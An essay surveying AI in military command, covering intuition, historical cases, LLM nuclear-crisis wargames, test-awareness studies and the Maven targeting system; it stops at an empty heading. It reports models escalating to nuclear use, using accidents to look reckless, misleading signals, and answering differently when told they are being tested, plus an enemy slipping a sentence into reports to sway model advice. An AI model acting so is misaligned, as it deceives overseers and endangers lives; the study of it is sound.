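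Generals rarely get the repeated practice, stable conditions and prompt feedback that make expert intuition reliable. A general may command in only one major war, against an enemy who changes his methods, and may not know for months whether a decision was right. Gerras and Hill point out that many of those who make mistakes in war also die before they can learn from them. Expert intuition is therefore least trustworthy in complex and uncertain situations, where people are supposed to be better than machines.

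### The surprise of October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence officers had been watching both armies mass for days. The officers assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Concept". It had succeeded in the spring of 1973, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, judged an attack unlikely, and none came.

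At the start of October, Zeira's analysts explained the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise. A junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass the papers on. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise could not easily explain. On 5 October a military intelligence report listed the signs of an Egyptian offensive but still rated the probability of war as low. Israel ordered a general mobilisation the next morning, too late for most reservists to reach the front before the attack.

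Siman-Tov had thought of the right explanation, so the failure was in choosing between explanations, and Dear's complaint about hierarchy describes part of the cause. The feedback from the spring was quick and clear, but it had also taught the wrong lesson. One correct forecast is weak evidence that the next will be right when the enemy can change his plans.

A formula might have helped by combining warning signs that an analyst could explain away one at a time. In an example with invented numbers, analysts start with a 5% chance of attack and see four signs, each three times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. If the signs are independent, the odds of attack rise from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 81%.

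But if three of the four signs are as common in a large exercise as before an attack, only the evacuation of the families counts as evidence, and the probability of an attack is 14%. Somebody has to decide whether that is the case, and an analyst who believed the Concept would probably have decided that it was. Even a 14% probability would have justified mobilising if a surprise attack did more than about six times as much harm as a needless mobilisation.

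### Whether a machine would do better

Meehl's formulas had advantages that a commander's staff would lack. They predicted clear outcomes, such as a student's grades, from cues that people had already chosen and often scored. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a 2026 essay on business strategy, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. By that reasoning, AI would take on forecasts of fuel consumption well before judgements about whether Egypt means to attack.

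Meehl himself recognised that a formula can miss cues nobody thought to list. He wrote that if a formula predicts a man will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The evacuation of the Soviet families was a similar cue, since few analysts would have listed it. In 1989, however, Meehl and two colleagues warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

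A language model can take account of a relevant fact that nobody listed in advance, such as a broken leg, but it may lack the consistency that made the formulas so good. In the mystery of the stolen book, GPT-5.6-Luna accused different characters in different attempts. A staff can reduce this variation by running a model a hundred times and comparing the answers, which it could hardly do with a general. Repetition will not correct a mistake the model makes every time, so Meehl's results are only indirect evidence about language models.

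Kahneman's conditions apply to machines as well. Gerras and Hill argue that a machine can survive its mistakes and learn from them, but it first needs feedback showing that they were mistakes. A system that had learned from the spring of 1973 would have received the same misleading lesson as Zeira. The lack of feedback from real wars hampers both machines and human commanders, unless simulations are good enough to supply it. Gerras and Hill also note that newer AI can learn from few examples or none. That helps a model take up an unfamiliar task, but not predict which past war the next one will resemble. A machine's real advantage is that anything it learns can reach every headquarters at once, whereas a general's experience leaves with him when he retires.

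The evidence of human failure also does not establish that machines would succeed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), replying to the optimists in *AI Command and Staff*, make the reverse mistake by inferring too much from a machine's failure. In an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025, student officers used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o while they planned the American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The system never suggested that Taiwan might matter, and Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI cannot reason abductively. But the students had not thought of Taiwan either. The exercise's lead facilitator noticed the omission, so the episode mainly shows that an experienced person saw something that both the students and an old model had missed. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

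Gerras and Hill would accept much of this. They allow that expert intuition may prove to be an inherent human advantage, and ask only that armies test whether it is. Their argument is a strong reason to do the research, but an army would need the results before replacing its commanders.

### Plans a commander cannot follow

If the tests went well and a machine planned better than most generals, its best plans might be the ones a general was most inclined to reject. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) illustrates this with the campaign against Vicksburg, a Confederate fortress on the Mississippi. In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant proposed to cross the river, cut loose from his supply lines and attack the town from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of his ablest subordinates, thought Grant was entering a trap that an enemy "would be glad to manoeuvre a year" to get him into. Sherman followed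 orders anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

Hill and Blair expect that the more creative an AI's plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. Go experts at first thought one of AlphaGo's best moves against Lee Sedol was a mistake. Hill and Blair add that asking the AI for its reasons may not help, because it can produce a comforting story that has little to do with how it reached the plan.

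Creative ideas are not always hard to understand, though. The mathematical solutions that Roman Sauer called deeply creative used a trick he knew well. Grant's plan was also easier to follow than to think of. Confederate cavalry had destroyed his supply depot at Holly Springs the previous December, and he had been surprised by how well his army could feed itself from the countryside. He could have told Sherman this, and Sherman could have checked how much food there was. A commander can check parts of a machine's plan in the same way, even if he cannot work out how the machine found it.

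Vicksburg is also a favorable example, because the plan worked. The field marshals who had to carry out Hitler's plan for the Ardennes thought it far too ambitious, and they were right. If only one in twenty of the plans that alarm a competent general is brilliant and the rest are bad, a machine must be nineteen times as likely to recommend any given brilliant plan as any given bad one before its recommendation implies an even chance of success. A long record of sound but ordinary plans would not show that the machine could tell them apart this reliably.

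Sherman had reasons to trust Grant that he would not have had with a machine: he had served under Grant, could argue with him, and knew that Grant would share the danger and answer for a defeat. Hill and Blair look to artillery for a substitute, where a battery fires only if independent calculations of its aim agree. They would give the same problem to several AI systems developed by different teams. Similar plans would give the commander grounds for trust, and people would investigate any disagreement.

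How well this works depends on how independent the systems are. Three systems that are each wrong 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will all be wrong together in only one case in a thousand. If half of each system's errors come from data that all three share, they will all be wrong together at least 5% of the time. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls the wider danger "algorithmic monoculture", in which headquarters that rely on the same models lose the variety of minds that might notice what the models miss.

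Requiring the systems to agree would also tend to filter out the plans that worry Hill and Blair most. If Grant and Sherman had planned the Vicksburg campaign separately, their disagreement would have sent Grant's plan back for scrutiny. It might be better to have the other systems criticize the plan and look for the enemy's best reply to it. Gunners can also see where a shell lands and correct their aim, while a commander who commits an army to the wrong plan may be unable to correct the mistake.

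Even a machine that had earned officers' trust could weaken their judgement. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) includes the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith on advice that is reliably better than a person's own judgement. Deferring to such advice is often rational. But officers who do so throughout their careers, and have to justify themselves only when they depart from a recommendation, may lose the ability to tell when they should.

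### War at machine speed

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, doubts that commanders will have time to assess plans at all. In *Humanity’s Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026), he predicts that AI will control all military operations in at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any country that requires people to approve the AI's decisions, or even just supervise them, will lose. His prediction assumes AI that can do every cognitive task as well as people can. He expects such AI by 2035, even after doubling the time given by the most pessimistic forecast he cites.

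Lacey imagines millions of drones attacking in waves. If a swarm of 10,000 loses 1,000 drones against the first of its ten targets, software agents instantly reassign the survivors. Higher-level agents move forces between regions. All of them follow the commander's intent, a document that may run to tens of thousands of pages. The commander gives it to the machines before the war and gives them no other orders.

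Hill and Gerras (2024) make the related argument, in the second essay of their series, that a person can slow a machine down until its advantage disappears. This challenges the common assumption that humans and machines must do better together than either would alone because they have different strengths. An officer who needs five minutes to check a recommendation, and receives sixty an hour, falls 48 further behind every hour. To keep up, he can approve recommendations in bundles, accept them unread, or quietly change the settings so that fewer reach him, but each of these leaves the machine making decisions that are officially his.

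How much speed is worth depends on how long the situation lasts. Let *q* be the chance that a decision is right for the situation at the start, *t* the time it takes, and *T* the average time before events make it useless. If such a change is equally likely at every moment, the chance that the decision is right and still of use is

$$q\,e^{-t/T}$$

Suppose a machine is right 70% of the time and answers in a second, while a staff is right 90% of the time but needs ten minutes. If situations last ten minutes on average, they will often change before the staff answers, so the staff's figure drops to 33% and the machine is far better. If they last a day, the staff is still right 89% of the time and should decide. The two do equally well when situations last about forty minutes. Lacey's argument is therefore very strong for defence against a drone swarm, but much weaker for a decision like Eisenhower's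 to commit his reserve, which his headquarters made over a day or more.

Lacey would answer that the fast battles will decide the war before any slow decision matters. Yet he concedes that the loser may refuse to accept defeat, that both sides may run out of drones and missiles, and that soldiers would then have to fight on the ground. He also reports that AI helped American forces plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, John Arquilla (2026), who also wrote *Bitskrieg*, judged the same war a failure for strategic air power, "even AI-aided". His judgement is a reason to doubt that faster targeting wins wars, even if it wins exchanges of fire.

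A faster commander would still face friction. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, speculates that a superintelligent commander would face almost none compared with a human one, though he accepts that perfect knowledge is impossible. Such a commander would lose no time to tired staff officers or late meetings, but it would still depend on sensors that an enemy can jam or deceive. If the enemy had a similar machine, each would create friction for the other.

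The one decision Lacey insists on leaving to people is whether to start a war, because false alarms have several times brought the world close to nuclear war. But he wants machines to be ready to respond without permission once an enemy attacks, so they would have to determine whether an attack had begun. In 1983 a Soviet warning computer reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the report was false. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, describes Petrov as the person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov made a successful abduction under extreme pressure, and Lacey's system would have to make that kind of inference without human help.

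Each side's fear of the other's machines could make such a judgement more dangerous. Payne recalled a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which the players imagined that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. They escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other's machines were more likely to escalate, and so tried to act first.

Much would depend on the written intent, because Lacey expects the machines to pursue it without moral restraint unless the staff has written the restraints in. He also wants staff officers to understand war more deeply than any staff before them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat hold that command intuition develops through practice and needs experience to sustain it, but these officers would get that practice and experience only in exercises and simulations. A longer document may also help less than Lacey hopes.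 A machine that understood its orders as well as a good subordinate would not need tens of thousands of pages, and one that did not could still face a situation the pages don't cover.

In one of Lacey's examples, heavy losses lead the machines to abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait and look for better opportunities elsewhere. He treats this as carrying out the intent, but it would mean giving up what the war was probably about. The government would have to decide in peacetime how many losses would justify abandoning the strait, and its allies would want a say.

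## How language models behave as leaders in simulated crises

A government considering letting a machine run a war would want to know how it behaves when both sides have nuclear weapons. No army has records of such a war, so researchers have language models play national leaders in invented crises. Kenneth Payne, whose earlier book predicted that machines would run military campaigns, describes a detailed experiment of this kind in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

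### The first studies

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2024. In each game, one language model played every country, with options ranging from messaging allies and building trade links to invasion and nuclear attack, according to Discover's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated significantly at the start. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, but most of the models took some.

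In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China, in a game with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Payne goes further and calls the models significantly more aggressive. Those models are now several generations old, but few later studies have put people and machines in the same crisis, and without that comparison it is hard to tell whether a machine is more reckless than a person would be.

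### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons. State Beta had a larger army and a leader described in the briefing as unpredictable. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

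Each model began every turn by assessing the crisis, the opponent's honesty and its own ability to forecast. It then predicted the opponent's next action and chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action before choosing its own.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a lead of five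 points ended the game.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Any nuclear-level action, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5–15% chance of going one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. The side that had the accident was told it was accidental, but the other side saw only the result.

Some scenarios had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. Others ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

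### Results with and without deadlines

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached nuclear use or a higher step | All-out nuclear strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Two, both accidental |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | One, deliberate |

The columns for wins leave out the games between copies of the same model.

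Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned they could escalate safely. Its highest step in a game was typically to deploy battlefield nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, its highest step typically fell between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning before doing so.

With only twelve games, GPT-5.2's six wins would have been split this unevenly between games with and without a deadline about 6% of the time, even if deadlines made no difference. The change in its behaviour is less likely to be due to chance. It reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

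GPT-5.2 never chose an all-out strike. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, and in another a campaign of several battlefield strikes, but the accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. Only the largest possible accident could have escalated the second choice that far. Some of the paper's footnotes describe the all-out strikes as choices, but the main text is clear that they were accidents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count them as the model's own behaviour. The objection is fair, since only Gemini's strike was deliberate.

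In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the step for battlefield nuclear use or a higher one. This figure was the basis for headlines such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). A commentary in War on the Rocks noted that Payne was more careful than most of the headlines. But his figure also counts two higher steps that are only threats against cities, so the share of games in which a side actually used a nuclear weapon may be a little lower.

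Across 658 decisions, no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Models de-escalated by attacking less, and the mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Threats seldom calmed a crisis. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

### What the game rewarded

Some of this behaviour follows from the rules. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the rules included no negotiated settlement, so a side could not gain anything by making a concession. As in *Age of LLM*, a side that won by nuclear attack still counted as the winner. The briefings also encouraged this behaviour. One warned that backing down would lead one ally after another to defect, and another told the models that "success requires decisive nuclear action". It is still odd that no model tried even a symbolic gesture, which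 scored only a few points below a diplomatic protest.

The figures for nuclear use are therefore mainly evidence about the choice of goals. Payne set territory as the measure of success, and the models pursued it. Most people would expect a human leader with the same briefing to apply values it didn't mention, such as a refusal to kill millions for a province. If models do not reliably do this, James Lacey's plan to govern a war through a long written statement of intent depends heavily on its drafters remembering to include such values.

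The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the scenarios' storylines, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a time limit. The deadline scenarios included an expected first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, while the open-ended ones dealt with alliances and rising powers. He acknowledges the problem, but thinks each model was consistent enough across scenarios that time pressure is the more likely cause. Running the alliance crisis again with a 15-turn limit would be a simple way to test this.

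Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human feedback, in which people tend to reward cautious answers. He thinks this training sets a high threshold for escalation that the certainty of defeat can overcome, but adds that an outsider cannot prove it. A simpler explanation would also fit much of the evidence: restraint keeps options open for later turns, so it loses that benefit on the last turn.

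### Describing an opponent and predicting it

The experiment is relevant to abduction because each model had to infer a hidden intention from signals that might be false, then base a forecast on that inference.

| Model | Average error in forecasts | Opponent's action compared with forecast | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points lower | 66% | 6% |
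| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points higher | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points lower | 51% | 8% |

These averages are hard to interpret. The conventional options, from a protest to all-out war, lie between 3 and 100 points, while the nuclear ones run from 125 to 1,000. An error of 85 could therefore mean mistaking a protest for a full-scale invasion, or it could be smaller than the gap between two kinds of nuclear attack. It would also help to compare the models with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. A model that only matched that rule would have shown only that it can extrapolate from past actions.

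The models' written assessments are more impressive than the averages. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 habitually threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude remained free to jump several steps when it suited. Claude also distinguished an opponent's dishonest signals from its apparently real determination to hold the territory. Lipton called this kind of inference, from evidence to a hidden cause, vertical.

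In several deadline games, however, an accurate description of an opponent's past behaviour led a model to predict its next move wrongly. In a race for mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 had chosen major conventional operations five turns in a row. Claude noted this "100% reliability" and predicted the same choice for turn 15, the last turn. Instead, GPT-5.2, which was behind, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won.

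In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening because it hadn't carried out an earlier nuclear threat. Claude considered that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behavior, but predicted only a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. Gemini made the same kind of mistake in another game. It warned that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but then predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 chose to give a final warning, which an accident turned into all-out war.

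Claude and Gemini had thought of the right explanation in these last two games, so the failure lay in selection. They treated a long record of restraint as evidence that GPT-5.2 was timid. But it could equally have been waiting. Suppose a timid opponent and a waiting one each hold back on an ordinary turn with probabilities *qₜ* and *q_w*. After *n* turns of restraint, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{waiting}\mid n)}{P(\text{timid}\mid n)}=\frac{P(\text{waiting})}{P(\text{timid})}\left(\frac{q_w}{q_t}\right)^n$$

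If both kinds of opponent are equally restrained before the deadline, the fraction in brackets is 1, and no number of quiet turns changes the odds. Someone who began by thinking there was a 30% chance that the opponent was waiting to strike on the last turn should still think so when that turn arrives. Both models knew the deadline, so they had the information to see that past turns were a poor guide to the final one.

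Israel's intelligence officers made a similar mistake in 1973, and the models in AbductionBench also tended to keep their first answer. Payne may have encouraged this habit by showing each model the opponent's last five signals and actions. His table of forecast errors combines games with and without deadlines, so the claim that forecasting failed under deadlines rests on a few striking examples from about 780,000 words of model output.

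It is less clear that GPT-5.2 deliberately exploited its reputation, though Payne sometimes suggests it did. On the turn of one of its accidental strikes, it publicly signalled exactly the campaign it had chosen, but the opponent could not see that signal in time because both sides moved at once. GPT-5.2 may instead have changed course when its position became desperate.

### Accidents and doubtful reports

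Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and affected 46 moves, or one in 14. After each accident, the game prompted the affected model to consider telling its opponent, but none did. Staying silent may have been sensible, since the opponent could not have checked the claim. Models also used their silence to their advantage. After an accident in a game against a copy of itself, Gemini planned to benefit from looking more reckless than it was.

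The models' misreading of their opponents is harder to defend. When an accident made an opponent's action go beyond its signal, the models attributed this to the opponent's character or intentions. After an accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 described a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the well-known human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances. A leader who never considers that an enemy's action may be accidental will overestimate the enemy's hostility.

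Accidents may also have distorted the analysis. Payne found that Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but usually went further than its signals at nuclear levels. He reads this as cunning. But at least one of the turns he prints lists the result of an accident as the model's action. If his statistics also count accidents this way, some of the apparent deception comes from accidents, because they happen only at nuclear levels and only push actions upwards.

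Claude did treat one alarming report with suspicion. According to the briefing in the first-strike scenario, the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, and whoever struck first would probably survive. Playing against Gemini, Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence and reasoned that acting on a mistake could start the war it was meant to prevent. Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. In the same scenario against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out strike on turn four. Claude's reasoning partly resembles Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, although Claude had a written hint that the intelligence was uncertain.

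*WARBENCH* tested nine models on 136 tactical situations from wars since 1945 and found that conflicting reports caused more trouble than missing information. The score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when contradictory reports replaced the same share. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict. Some loss was probably unavoidable, since nobody can choose the right target from a false report of its location. But contradictory reports should at least prompt someone to check, as Clausewitz noted, and a staff that relied on these models would often miss that warning.

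### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues asked simpler questions than Payne did, and asked them far more often. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 situations based on scholarship and data about past crises. In the 76 situations about escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state to take one of five actions: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. Other situations dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of each situation five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

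No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. These results look very different from Payne's, although both studies tested GPT-5.2.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Payne's 95% is a share of games, and each game contains many decisions. If every move carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a 16-turn game between two players would have 32 moves and a 48% chance of at least one nuclear strike. At 4% per move, the chance would be 73%. Payne lists 28 moves at or above the level of nuclear use that were followed by another turn. These make up about 4% of all moves, and any strikes on the final turn would raise that share. A system that almost always gives safe advice may therefore still be dangerous over a whole war.

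The rest of the difference probably comes from the format. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, so no model had to deal with an opponent's reply or an approaching deadline. Their scenarios also involved real states, and in a small sample, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The models' inconsistency is the more worrying result for a headquarters. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the questions, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers allowed some randomness in the answers and shuffled the order of the options, as might happen in ordinary use. Repeating the question would help, but a commander in a hurry may ask only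 once.

A model can be consistent without being cautious. Of the eight models, Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. A model's behaviour in one field also does not predict its behaviour in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven.

The models' advice varied considerably with the state they were advising. Averaged over the models, advice to North Korea included a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time, compared with about 10% for the United States. The gap may reflect differences in doctrine rather than prejudice, since some states openly threaten early nuclear use. But it suggests that a model's advice may mix up what a government is likely to do with what it ought to do, and a commander needs to know which of the two the advice describes.

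Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They clearly increased nuclear recommendations for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Payne saw a much larger change in GPT-5.2, which is another reason to repeat his deadline test with the story held constant.

### When the model knows it is a test

Any such study assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would in a headquarters. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that adding one sentence to the prompt can change a model's answer. He asked 20 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war to force another government to change its policy. Each question forecast the probability of success, support at home, civilian casualties,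 military casualties and economic cost, each as either high or low. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with an opening sentence telling it that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

With the sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell for all 20 models, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it dropped from 27 to almost zero. The probability of success was the largest influence on the score for 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties were the largest influence for 12 with it.

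The models became more peaceful on average, mostly because they gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin found no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilian casualties, and they also gave less weight to military casualties and economic cost. An evaluator who looked only at the average score would miss these changes in how the models reached their answers.

The result means that a reassuring score on an openly labelled safety test is weak evidence about the advice a model will give a general who never mentions alignment. It does not show that the models were hiding their real preferences. They may have taken the sentence as an instruction to apply human values, much as an officer might answer differently if told that a question came from an ethics examiner.

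It also complicates Payne's results, though the direction of the effect is hard to predict. A model that recognised his crisis as a game might use imaginary weapons freely, as people do in board games. If it took the crisis for a safety test, it might hold back. In war, there is also a risk of manipulation: if a single sentence can halve a model's willingness to fight, an enemy who slips such a sentence into its incoming reports may be able to influence its advice.

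### Comparisons with people

Payne had no human players, so his results cannot show whether people would have done better. A fair comparison would be with officers or officials playing the same game under the same rules, and some of them would probably use imaginary nuclear weapons too. The fact that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is a weaker comparison, because leaders in those years made their decisions knowing that real people would die, perhaps including themselves.

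In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities who had played governments and other organisations in exercises about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of actions. They made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the opening round, and between 16% and 33% of the time in the next.

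Each list had three to six actions, so picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students about as often as random picks would. The low agreement doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the students were not experts and two groups of students might also have disagreed with each other. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the crisis went on, so escalation over several rounds is not unique to machines.

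The models' explanations focused on stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about what an adversary might do. The models in Payne's games wrote a great deal about their adversaries, but he had required them to. Each turn he asked them to rate the opponent's honesty, forecasting and self-knowledge, and to justify any difference between their own action and the one they predicted. The quality of what they wrote is good evidence that they can reason about an opponent when asked, but weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted, which a commander would need if nobody thought to ask.

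*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. It favours concrete cases, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human participants. Concrete cases would be less artificial, but they also give a model more published opinion to repeat, whereas an invented country forces it to work from the briefing.

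### How each side can read the results

Optimists can point out that these models tracked an opponent's reputation, bluffed, and distinguished a rival's stated aims from its real ones. Their worst mistakes were ones that human staffs have also made. Developers have since replaced all three of Payne's models with stronger ones, and some of the faults may be easy to fix. A staff could ask the model to list what the opponent might do if it knew this was its last chance, or to consider whether a sudden escalation could be an accident.

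A sceptic can answer that the machine should not need the reminder. Payne's game resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Textbooks explain that cooperation may collapse in the final round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. The models' training data almost certainly included this idea, yet they still relied on the opponent's record on the last turn. This is a practical example of Larson's problem of relevance. A machine is of little use to a commander if it has learned the right explanation but does not give it weight when it applies.

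The sceptic's case is strongest here, and the nuclear totals add little to it. But the evidence shows a weakness in particular models, and Hunter and Bowen's argument requires a limit that applies to all machine learning. Claude doubted the first-strike report and set aside the explanation strongly suggested in its briefing, which is evidence against such a limit.

Payne has published his code, so a staff college could have officers play against GPT-5.2 with the same briefings and deadline. If most of them predicted the last-turn strike, sceptics would have evidence, which they now lack, of a human advantage.

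## What headquarters have handed to AI so far

Armed forces put AI into their headquarters without waiting for such a comparison. By late 2026, AI in American and NATO headquarters supplied information, drafted options and recommended some of them, the first three of the four ways a machine might replace a commander. No government has announced that it lets a machine decide in a senior commander's place.

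### The Maven Smart System

The American company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the US armed forces. The system grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how an officer uses it. Image-recognition programs search satellite pictures and live drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. The officer sees these on one map, along with radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. For a selected target, Maven ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the officer can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The officer then orders the strike and watches the result.

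Language models came later. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Interpreting intentions is the kind of abduction that Hunter and Bowen held machine learning could not perform. Maven's use of language models does not refute their claim, because the published figures on Maven measure speed and volume, not how often a model interprets an intention correctly.

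In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison somewhat overstates Maven's advantage, because the smaller cell was not fighting a real enemy. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Users range from operators in the field to the President, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, gave to Congress.

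NATO has its own version, which reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network. Officers have been slower to use it. In March, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of NATO's joint headquarters, told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do. Colonel Arnel David, who runs the programme, said in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* at the end of November that the generals and admirals supported it but many of his peers would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

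### Who decided in the war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Maven helped find targets and match weapons to them. Under the procedure CSIS describes, a person checks the machine's labels and orders each strike. Public accounts do not show how closely anyone checked the labels during these strikes.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty people working eight hours each could have spent almost ten minutes on every target if they had done nothing else. The real number of staff was probably far larger, and armed forces usually choose many targets before a war begins, so the pace alone does not prove that approval was a formality. Finding out would require records of how long officers spent on each target and how often they refused approval.

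Stanley told Congress that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, in the same statement, that coordinating targets in the region now took hours instead of weeks. The two claims probably refer to different steps. Both describe speed, which is no gain if the strike hits the wrong target. Harper reports that by September Stanley was describing the department as "really good" at tactical uses of AI. He added that the department had underestimated how long wars would last, and that supplying a campaign for months or years was still a challenge.

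### Agents and planning software

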